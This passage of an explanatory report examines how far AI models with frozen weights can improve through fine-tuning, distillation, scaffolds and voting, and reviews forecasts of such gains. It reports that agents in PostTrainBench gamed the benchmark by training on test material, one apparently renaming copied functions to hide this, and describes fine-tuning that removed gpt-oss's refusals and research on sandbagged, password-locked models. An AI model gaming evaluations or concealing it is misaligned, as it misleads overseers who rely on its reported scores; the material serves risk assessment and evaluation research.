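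Most of this gain was upward drift, because when Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1 did not exist and nobody had published a good recipe for training a model to reason at length. On SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, much of the improvement was achievable from the start. A new open model probably has less to gain, because it has usually been trained to reason before release.

Outside developers can still specialise a newer model for particular kinds of work. The company Noeri adapts open models to a customer's tasks. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports that its version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 66.0% on PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks. The best result for Claude Opus 5.5 was 55.4%, and it cost four times as much per task. On a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Noeri's model scored 40.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18.5%. These results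 do not measure the effect of fine-tuning alone, because Noeri changes the training data, the scaffold and the weights together. They also do not measure how much DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved, because they compare it with another company's model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below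 its "High" risk threshold in both fields.

Fine-tuning substantially raised several biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. But the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 overall. In cybersecurity, the gain on the hardest puzzle-style challenges was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either field.

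Wallace and colleagues think the cybersecurity gain was small because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before release. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, and these problems have little to do with security. GPT-4, by contrast, gained 25 points in METR's experiment because OpenAI's post-training started from the raw pretrained model.

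The study may underestimate the worst case even for 2025. As Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, their specialist training sets were fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did no further pretraining. Their result is best read as an estimate of the elicitation gap at release. Since anyone can keep a copy of gpt-oss, someone could repeat the exercise with later scaffolds, data and training methods, and the 2025 result does not measure how much better that would work.

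### AI agents as trainers

AI agents may be able to replace part of the skilled team that the imagined attacker needed. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents the whole job of fine-tuning a small model. In each run, an agent received one of four pretrained models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one of seven tests to improve on, one H100 chip, internet access and 10 hours. It received no training data or starter code. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model, and a run that broke them got the score the model had before fine-tuning.

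In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval, a programming test. It found a public data set, removed examples that matched the test, and started training on 203,000 of the rest. That training would have taken far too long and was cut off after nearly six hours. The agent then tried 20,000 examples and finally 30,000. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62, and the chip cost up to $30 more.

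*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports later results and introduces a scaffold made for this job. The scaffold chooses possible training methods from a library of more than 300 research papers, then changes one part of the training at a time so that the agent can tell which change helped.

| Who did the fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (question only in the prompt) | 7.5% |
| Nobody (solved examples added to the prompt) | 18.1% |
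| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

The second row changes how to interpret the early results. A pretrained model often fails because it writes its answer in the wrong format, and a few solved examples in the prompt can fix that without any training. A better prompt would therefore have produced about two thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's gain. The results from late 2026 are well above 18.1%, so those agents did more than fix the format.

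On narrow tasks, agents can already beat the developers. One agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scores 67%. The agent trained the model for that one test, whereas Google wanted a model that was good at many things. Agents remain far behind on harder tasks. TrainExplorer's models averaged 11% on competition mathematics and 35% on creative writing, compared with 29% and 70% for the developers' versions.

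Some agents also cheated. An automated judge flagged 12 of 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study, for using test material in training. In one of them, the agent had renamed copied functions, apparently to disguise them. The judge may have missed other cases, and the scores for those runs would be too high.

The setting also makes the trainer's task easier. A frontier agent is much more capable than the 4-billion-weight model it trains, and the public data it downloads may include answers from stronger models. A capped model at the frontier would have to train a model as capable as itself. Rank and colleagues expect that matching the developers' versions will probably take reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models or new methods. Their agents nearly always used supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second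 stage.

### Does reinforcement learning reveal ability or add it?

The main evidence on whether fine-tuning adds abilities or only brings out existing ones comes from tests that give models many attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models with versions further trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The further-trained versions did better when given one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models caught up and then solved more of the problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

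A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose an untrained model solves problem A on 5% of its attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises the success rate on A to 60% and lowers the rate on B to zero, so the average rises from 3% to 30%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model could no longer solve B.

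Qwen2.5-32B followed this pattern. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the pretrained model solved about 9 percentage points more than a version trained with reinforcement learning when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also read a pretrained model's solutions to the hardest school word problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, they found at least one attempt with sound reasoning, so the model was not just guessing. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but that the pretrained model could already produce them.

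In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object that a fall in the total can hide new abilities. During training, the model usually makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes the model practically certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot improve on this, but it does make the model's solutions less varied, and the model can lose the ability to solve other problems. In their experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, going from 5 passes through the training problems to 20 raised the single-attempt score on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

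Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems. The model learned early in training to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained it only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it solved more problems within 256 attempts than it had before training, at least on difficult tests. This is good evidence that the loss comes from the usual training recipe and is avoidable. It is weaker evidence of new ability, because some of the problems the model had failed may only have been very hard for it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

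Longer training gives mixed results too. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), it can expand the range of problems a model solves in subjects where the pretrained model was weak. In mathematics and programming, where the model is often already good, it may add little or make the model forget how to solve easier problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features, or patterns of activity inside the networks, that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. This favours the view that training adds something new, although most of what it strengthened was already there.

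*LUMOS* (2026) compares training methods and suggests that the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on model size. In smaller models it appears to build real reasoning ability, while at 32 billion weights it mostly helps the model find right answers in fewer attempts. If this continues at larger sizes, a capped model near human level would gain mainly in reliability. But a trend measured only up to 32 billion weights is weak evidence about much larger models.

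Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between keeping rare solutions, making reliable ones more reliable and discovering new ones, and argues that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly does the second. This can still be a large practical gain. A user with an exact verifier could let the untrained model try hundreds of times and check each answer, but most users have no such verifier. Reinforcement learning needs one only during training. Afterwards, the model can give the right answer on its first attempt, even to users who could not have picked it out of a hundred attempts.

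### Measuring what a model learns in bits

Besides counting attempts, another way to tell the two cases apart is to ask how much information the model had to take from the training data. Interconnects points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat supervised fine-tuning on millions of mathematics examples, which is easier to explain if the model already had most of the ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formula in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

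In one thought experiment, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob one answer at a time in a code based on the model's predictions, so answers the model rates as more likely take fewer bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so they end up with the same fine-tuned model.

The *excess description length* is the number of bits Alice sent, minus the number the finished model would need for the same number of new answers. With n examples,

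EDL = Σ [loss on example i just before training on it − average loss of the finished model on new examples].

The sum runs over all n examples, and the loss on each is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The loss is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0.0145 bits at 99%.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a model starts with a 50% probability on each answer. If it already has the skill, it might need only 10 examples to see what the questions are asking for, after which it gives every right answer 99%. If it lacks the skill, it might need 500. In a third case the answers are coin tosses and there is nothing to learn. (The numbers are made up.)

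| Case | Bits Alice sends | Bits the finished model needs for 1,000 new answers | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill was already there | 24 | 14.5 | 10 |
| The model had to learn the skill | 507 | 14.5 | 493 |
| Random answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same score before training and the same score after it, and differ only in how the model gets from one to the other. Donoway and colleagues note that this difference matters for safety, because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a skill the model already has, while teaching it a new one takes more of both.

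The measure depends on the training method. A method that learns slowly keeps the model's prediction error high for longer and gives a higher figure, even if the skill is no newer to the model. The model also appears to learn quickly at first because it is learning the answer format. The formula needs example answers, which reinforcement learning does not use, so it cannot directly settle the dispute over Yue and colleagues' results.

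### Tests with deliberately hidden skills

Researchers usually don't know a model's true ability, so they can't tell how much of it fine-tuning has brought out. To measure this, they train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and testers then try to reach that score by fine-tuning the model, without using the password.

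*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully recover a hidden skill. It could also restore other hidden skills that the demonstrations did not cover. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., 2025) tested models whose skills were hidden more thoroughly. Prompts still recovered the skills on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task.

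Testers can also recover hidden performance without any training. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to make four models underperform on general-knowledge questions. Switching off a small share of each model's attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words, recovered a substantial part of the lost performance with the weights unchanged, though the gain varied by model. Different methods work in different cases, so the failure of one is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. The gpt-oss result is more convincing because it included several methods.

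Fine-tuning may bring out skills more easily in password-locked models than in ordinary ones. A password-locked model already learned the skill before a little extra training hid it, and a little more training can undo that. A skill that pretraining left half-formed has never worked reliably, and researchers have no password they can use to measure how good it could become.

### Learning from a stronger teacher

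The largest gain for Qwen2.5-32B came from *distillation*, which is supervised fine-tuning on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. Yue and colleagues found that distilled models, unlike those trained by reinforcement learning, often solved problems that the original model could not solve even with many attempts. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the model produces itself, while a teacher can supply solutions that the model would almost never find.

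DeepSeek tried both methods on the same pretrained Qwen model. It scored 47% on AIME 2024 after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, which itself scored 79.8%. The distilled model did not surpass its teacher, as one would expect of a model trained to imitate.

Under a cap that applied to every model, weaker models could still catch up with the strongest one this way, but the strongest would have no better model to learn from. Developers could instead have it make many attempts or use an elaborate scaffold, then train it on the answers that pass a verifier. This is close to reinforcement learning and has the same weakness, since the model must first produce the right answer and the verifier must identify it. The trained model may also keep only part of the gain from the extra attempts or scaffold, as happened when Gai and colleagues trained a small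 model on its own scaffold's transcripts.

Even if a company withdrew a stronger model when the cap took effect, data sets of its answers could remain in circulation, and people could keep using them to train capped models. Human experts can also write training examples wherever they are still better than the model, but they are slow. If each worked example took an hour, 400 people would need a year to produce a set as large as the one DeepSeek prepared with R1.

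## Theoretical limits of frozen weights

Experiments can test only the methods people have already invented, so whether there is a limit to how much a model can improve with frozen weights is partly a theoretical question. Several proofs show that a language model with enough memory can carry out any computation that any computer can, which seems to imply that there is no limit. According to a more recent argument, there must be one, though scaffold changes can produce large gains before a model reaches it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proofs don't account for the resources needed, errors or who writes the program.

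### Any computation, given the right prompts

A language model with a limited context window can receive only a finite number of different inputs. If it always picks the most likely next word, each input has one fixed response. Such a system cannot perform computations that need unlimited memory.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) removed this limit by connecting Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with frozen weights, to an external memory. Simple software fetches a prompt from the memory, fills in stored values, sends it to the model and saves any new values in the output. The prompts made the model imitate a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any program written there. This machine has 15 internal states and two symbols, which gives 30 combinations, but one state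 ignores the symbol, so 29 prompts cover them all. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the right output every time. Since the model always gives the same output to the same prompt, this was enough to prove that the model and memory together can run any program.

In this proof, the software around the model performs some of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, object that it can "offload computational responsibility" from the model, and they remove the external memory. They append Gemini 1.5 Pro's output to a growing text, which the model processes a little at a time. With a single system prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed to imitate the same machine.

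Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single network of fixed size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a simple instruction language, and the network carries it out step by step in its written reasoning. A program that takes t steps on a Turing machine takes at most about t log t steps on the network. But Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so the proof doesn't show that a trained model could do the same.

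These results are weak evidence of what a model can do in practice. A laptop with enough memory is universal in the same sense, but it can't prove theorems until someone writes a program that does. In the 2023 construction, the model does the job of a table with 29 rows, and the method for solving a problem is entirely in the program on the tape. The construction is also very slow. If each model call took one second, a program of a billion steps would take 32 years, while an ordinary processor could simulate the same machine in seconds.

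Reliability is the other gap. Schuurmans could check every prompt the model would receive, which nobody can do for ordinary work. Some models still failed. The prompts also had to avoid instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else", because the model did not follow them reliably.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now let the model make three independent attempts at each step and take the majority answer. If each attempt is right with probability p, at least two of the three are right with probability

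p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is 99.97% for p = 0.99. Over 100 steps, the chance of success rises to about 97%.

| Steps in the task | One attempt per step | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0% | 5% | 91% |

Tripling inference compute can turn a task that usually fails into one that nearly always succeeds, with no change to the weights. Small improvements in accuracy per step also let a model complete much longer tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

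The single-attempt figures underestimate agents that can notice and repair their mistakes, as the coding agent did when its test of the delivery fix failed. They may overestimate agents that can't, because *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before each answer reduced it.

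### When attempts share their mistakes

The gain from voting depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that half of the model's errors come from steps it gets wrong every time, perhaps because it has misunderstood a rule. Voting can't fix these steps, which make up one in 200. Three attempts per step then give a 60% chance of completing 100 steps, and no number of attempts can raise it above 61%.

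The usual measure of shared error is the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two models with the same error rate always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to calculate how often two models are both wrong. If each has error rate e, it becomes

chance that both are wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e).

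If each model is wrong on 1% of steps (e = 1%), two independent models are both wrong on 0.01% of steps. At a correlation of 0.26, they are both wrong on 0.27%, or 27 times as often. The 0.26 comes from the same study, in which Gorbett and colleagues used open models' internal activity to read their judgements of whether statements were true. It is the average for pairs of models from different families. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of 0.36, but mixing families hardly changed how often both models accepted a false statement (8.9% for mixed pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs). With another way of reading the judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

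Other studies suggest that using models from several companies helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

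Choosing among the models' answers, by vote or any other method, must fail when every answer is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens across 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics test and on 12.7% of PhD-level science questions that they had to answer in their own words. The first figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, but it is over twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Those correlations can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is.

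### A million steps without an error

A system called MAKER showed that voting can keep a model accurate over more than a million steps when its errors are nearly independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually failed beyond five or six disks.

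MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call gave the model a strategy for the whole puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return only the next move and the new position. The scaffold sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded responses that were too long or incorrectly formatted, since those more often contained wrong answers.

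If a model gives the right answer with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, which is the worst case, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At 99% accuracy per move, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and a lead of four would give a 99% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes for s steps grows roughly as s log s. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for a lead of three to suffice, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

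The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Every step was small and of the same kind, and each call needed only the disk positions and the last move from the previous step. Correct answers to the same step were always identical, so the scaffold could count votes by comparing text. Meyerson and colleagues knew the right move at every point, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the required vote lead before starting the full run.

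The errors were mostly random slips, which voting can remove. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. There were exceptions, including one step that took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. The exam questions that all 67 of Chen's models failed are different, because voting can't supply missing knowledge, and a model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem will usually fail again on the next attempt.

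Most real work also doesn't come divided into tiny steps. Someone redesigning the web shop's checkout has to decide what the steps are, and two good designs will rarely be identical. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between having insights and executing a plan, and say their result concerns only execution. They had promising early results with a version that splits multiplication problems into steps by itself, but it is unclear how many important tasks a model could divide this way.

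### The argument for a ceiling

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, September 2026) argues that frozen weights probably limit a coding agent eventually, but don't guarantee that its progress until then will be slow or steady. The argument combines a simple proof with two assumptions.

The proof concerns an agent that repeatedly revises its work. Let V be the quality of the work on a scale from 0 to 1, and let η_t be the expected gain in round t. Since quality can never exceed 1, the gains can't add up to more than the room left at the start:

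η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(start).

If the work starts at 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, at most 40 rounds can each add 0.01 or more. Later gains must shrink towards zero. The same reasoning applies to any lower ceiling B. An agent that gained at least a fixed amount in every round would eventually pass any ceiling.

This is true, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had a computer check the algebra. But it isn't specific to frozen weights, since an agent whose weights changed daily could also improve only so far on a scale that ends at 1. Measures with no maximum, such as the length of task an agent can complete, don't impose this limit. An agent's benchmark score can therefore flatten while the agent keeps getting better at harder work.

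One assumption is that rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of results an agent can reach. For example, when a test fails at random, the agent might write a small script that isolates the problem, which lets it check fixes it previously had no way to test. The other assumption is that for any weights W, there is a best achievable quality, V*(W), across all the scaffolds the model itself can construct. If both hold, an agent with frozen weights can improve suddenly, but it can never exceed V*(W) unless its weights change.

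They measured neither assumption. The first is almost certainly true for tasks that need outside information, because a model without web access can't look up today's exchange rate however often it tries, but it is less clear for tasks that depend on reasoning. The second is harder to assess because nobody can try every scaffold.

To test the first, they propose running one frozen model on a fixed set of tasks in four scaffolds, though they did not run the experiment. In the simplest scaffold, the model would have no tools. In the second it could run tests, in the third it could search code, and in the last it could write and keep its own tools. If better scaffolds let the model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't, the share of tasks solved in at least one of many attempts should level off higher with each step up. If the share levelled off at the same point in all four, the extra tools would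 only be helping the model reach the same solutions sooner. Liu and Han's test of Claude Opus 5 with fewer tools does not settle the question, because the model could reach the same results with the tools it had left.

### What the coding data show

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured whether a group of agents could exceed the limits of a single agent. They ran 30 agents on 55 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Half of the agents used Claude Sonnet and half used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The study tested three kinds of feedback between rounds, with five runs of each combination. A majority vote would have failed on 23 of the 55 tasks (42%), and there was at least one task that none of the 30 agents solved.

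The 42% needs careful interpretation because ties count as failures. If all 15 Haiku agents failed on a task, the vote failed too, even if every Sonnet agent had solved it. When each model's agents voted separately, the vote failed on 8 tasks for Sonnet (14.5%, against 14.7% for the average single agent) and 30 for Haiku (54.5%, against 56.5%). Voting within one model gained almost nothing because its agents mostly failed on the same tasks. The researchers caution that one company's models and three similar prompts are close to the weakest possible test of diversity, and that agents from different companies might do better.

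The slowdown in progress is weak evidence of a ceiling. Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 in the first round of revision to 0.068 and then 0.029, as the proof would suggest. But the agents stopped work on each task once they had solved it, so the later rounds were left with harder tasks. In 401 sessions of real AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one saved version to the next. The same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, where frozen weights played no part, because people make large changes first and then polish.

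The paper also proves that picking the best answer from several agents can't raise the ceiling above that of the best agent. "Ceiling" here means the highest quality an agent reaches on any task. If two agents each solve a different problem perfectly, the pair has the same ceiling as either agent alone, even though it solves twice as many problems. Chen's measure, the share of problems that none of the agents solves, is more useful for judging how much work a group can do.

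### A scaffold that contains the answer

The idea of a ceiling is incomplete without a limit on which scaffolds count. If every possible scaffold counts, nearly all models have the same ceiling, and it includes every problem whose solution anyone could write down. For example, suppose the scaffold for the delivery bug already contains the corrected line of code and an instruction to paste it in. Almost any model could then fix the bug, including one that could never have found it. A scaffold could supply a long mathematical proof in the same way.

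Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues count only the scaffolds a model can construct itself, which excludes an answer that someone else pasted in. But a model could write a short program that tries every possible change to the shop's code, starting with the shortest, and runs the tests on each. This would eventually find a fix that passes, if one exists, though for most real bugs the search would take longer than the age of the universe. With unlimited time, even a modest model could therefore find any solution that an exact verifier can recognise.

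A useful ceiling must therefore include a budget, such as the best result a model can achieve in a week for $1,000. That ceiling rises as computation gets cheaper, even if the weights never change. It also depends on who designs the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a strong model did better with an improvement process it designed itself than with ready-made ones, while a medium model did worse with its own.

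Their ceiling also applies only while the weights stay frozen, and a scaffold can start a fine-tuning run that changes them. In SEAL, the model writes its own training examples and learns from them, which can raise V*(W) itself. Its performance on earlier tasks fell as the updates accumulated, so this route may also have a limit.

### Crediting the model, the software or the people

Testing a weaker model in the same scaffold is one way to find out where a gain comes from. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new scaffold raises a strong model's score from 20% to 70%, and that a weak model scores 5% without it. If the weak model reaches 65% in the new scaffold, the scaffold accounts for most of the gain. If it reaches only 10%, the scaffold depends on an ability that only the strong model has. In that case, the 50-point gain can't be fairly divided between the strong model and the scaffold,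 because neither could have produced it alone.

By this test, much of the best theory-of-mind score is due to the software, since fixed rules answered most of the questions without calling the model. MAKER is a more mixed case. People chose the strategy and divided the task into steps, voting made the results reliable, and the model carried out each move. Several other models, or an ordinary program of a few lines, could have carried out the moves. The experiment established that a scaffold can make an unreliable component reliable, which would also be valuable in tasks that no ordinary program can do.

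Who wrote the scaffold also matters. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) notes that a capable coding model can repair its own scaffold, while a small or specialised model needs an outside model to do it, which puts some of the outside model's ability into the scaffold. Writing a good scaffold and working well in one are different skills, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites research by Lin and colleagues that measures them separately.

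Another check is whether the scaffold was finished before its author saw the tasks, since it then can't contain their answers. GPT-6 Astra's gain on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games passes this check. But no test sharply separates the model's own reasoning from the help it gets from tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that an agent that writes a test for its code is reasoning about the code, and when it runs the test it has gained a new tool.

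How much a capped model can improve depends on the source of the gain. Solutions that people build into a scaffold can spread expert knowledge to many more users, but they can't take the system beyond what the experts already know. A scaffold that gives the model memory, exact feedback or many more attempts doesn't have this limit, because it can help the model find solutions that nobody knew when the scaffold was written.

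## Forecasts of later gains and the safety margins based on them

Frozen weights may limit what a model can do with a given budget, but we can't predict from theory how soon people will get near that limit. A company deciding whether to release a model, or a government choosing where to set a cap, has to guess how much the model will improve later and leave a safety margin. The few published forecasts are rough, and current safety rules mostly don't specify how large that margin should be.

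### A forecast of tenfold gains per year

The most explicit forecast is *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), in which Lifland, Becker and Campos extended the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues into a trend over time. They did this for SaferAI, which was working on numerical estimates of AI risk, because they wanted to know how capable a model could become after its weights were published or stolen.

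They measured each enhancement by the increase in training compute that would produce the same improvement, and counted only those that used at most 10% of the original training compute and at most 100 times the original inference compute. Published gains usually come from favourable tests, so they reduced each one to a guess at the gain on an average task. For example, a web browser improved question answering about as much as 20 times the training compute would. They judged that this gain applied to two fifths of the relevant work, so they recorded it as 8 times.

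Next they combined the gains within each type of enhancement. A later technique got an exponent between 0, if it added nothing to the earlier ones, and 1, if it multiplied them in full. Solved examples in the prompt counted as 26 and chain of thought as 3, with an exponent of 0.5, so prompting as a whole came to 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45. Finally they sorted the five types from the largest gain, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

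total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13.

| Type of enhancement | Gain by October 2023 | Exponent | Factor in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data for fine-tuning | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Choosing among solutions | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

The factors multiply to about 45,000. The same five gains would total 169 if their types overlapped completely, and about 860 million if they multiplied in full.

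A line through the totals for different dates rises about tenfold a year. That rate depends heavily on the 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary. It is about fourfold with 0.3 and about fortyfold with 0.8. They ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously and say that the data are insufficient without new experiments. In their table, the running total for fine-tuning data also jumps without explanation from 30 to 134 at a technique that they credit with no added gain, perhaps because a row is missing. Without the jump, the overall total would fall from 45,000 to about 19,000.

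Other errors bias the estimate in both directions. Newer enhancements tend to use more inference compute, so part of the trend reflects higher spending, but the list also omits enhancements whose gain nobody could calculate. Lifland and colleagues expect these errors to roughly cancel out, though this is also a guess.

The larger problem for a fixed model is that the trend combines results from many different models. Lifland and colleagues expect diminishing returns when people keep improving the same one. They doubt, for example, that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which limits the possible gain on that task to less than about 10,000-fold. Tenfold growth a year would reach 100,000-fold in five years. The forecast may be a fair summary of what the field found between 2020 and 2023, but it doesn't support extrapolation over a long halt.

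There seems to be no later forecast of gains after a halt to pretraining. The closest is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which forecasts agents' time horizons if compute grows more slowly than it has recently. In its model, better algorithms depend on investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, and software alone cannot produce runaway progress. But the model describes a succession of newly trained systems. It doesn't cover a ban on pretraining, under which companies could still be free to buy ever more chips for inference, fine-tuning and scaffold design.

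### Why combination matters so much

Suppose three enhancements each improve a model as much as 5 times the training compute would. Together they are equivalent to 125 times the compute if their gains multiply, but only 5 times if they overlap completely because all three fix the same weakness. The formula above, with its 0.6, would give about 23 times.

Converting these figures into years of progress requires a growth rate for training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 125-fold gain equals three years of growth and a fivefold gain equals one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a worked example in which compute grows more slowly, at threefold a year, and algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, for a combined ninefold growth. The table uses yearly rates of threefold, fivefold and ninefold. It is an illustration, since neither the gains nor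 the growth rates are measurements.

| Yearly growth | Complete overlap (5 times) | Partial overlap (23 times) | Full multiplication (125 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 5-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 9-fold | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |

How far enhancements overlap matters more here than the growth rate, but the evidence on overlap is thin and mixed. Lifland and colleagues found one usable case, on the question-answering test HotpotQA. They estimated that the LATS scaffold improved scores as much as about 400 times the training compute would, and the simpler ReAct as much as about 4 times. If these gains multiplied fully, the combination would match 1,600 times the compute, and their estimate for it was about 1,850. All three estimates depend on the same doubtful line through two models' scores.

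In more recent results, some gains overlap almost completely and others reinforce each other. Worked examples in the prompt add almost nothing to a model whose developer has trained it to reason. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a log of past moves hardly helped GPT-5.5 until the model could also run programs on the log, so multiplying their separate gains would have underestimated their combined effect. A forecaster therefore can't use one exponent for every combination, and would do better to test the best combinations directly on one model.

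### From numerical buffers to general promises

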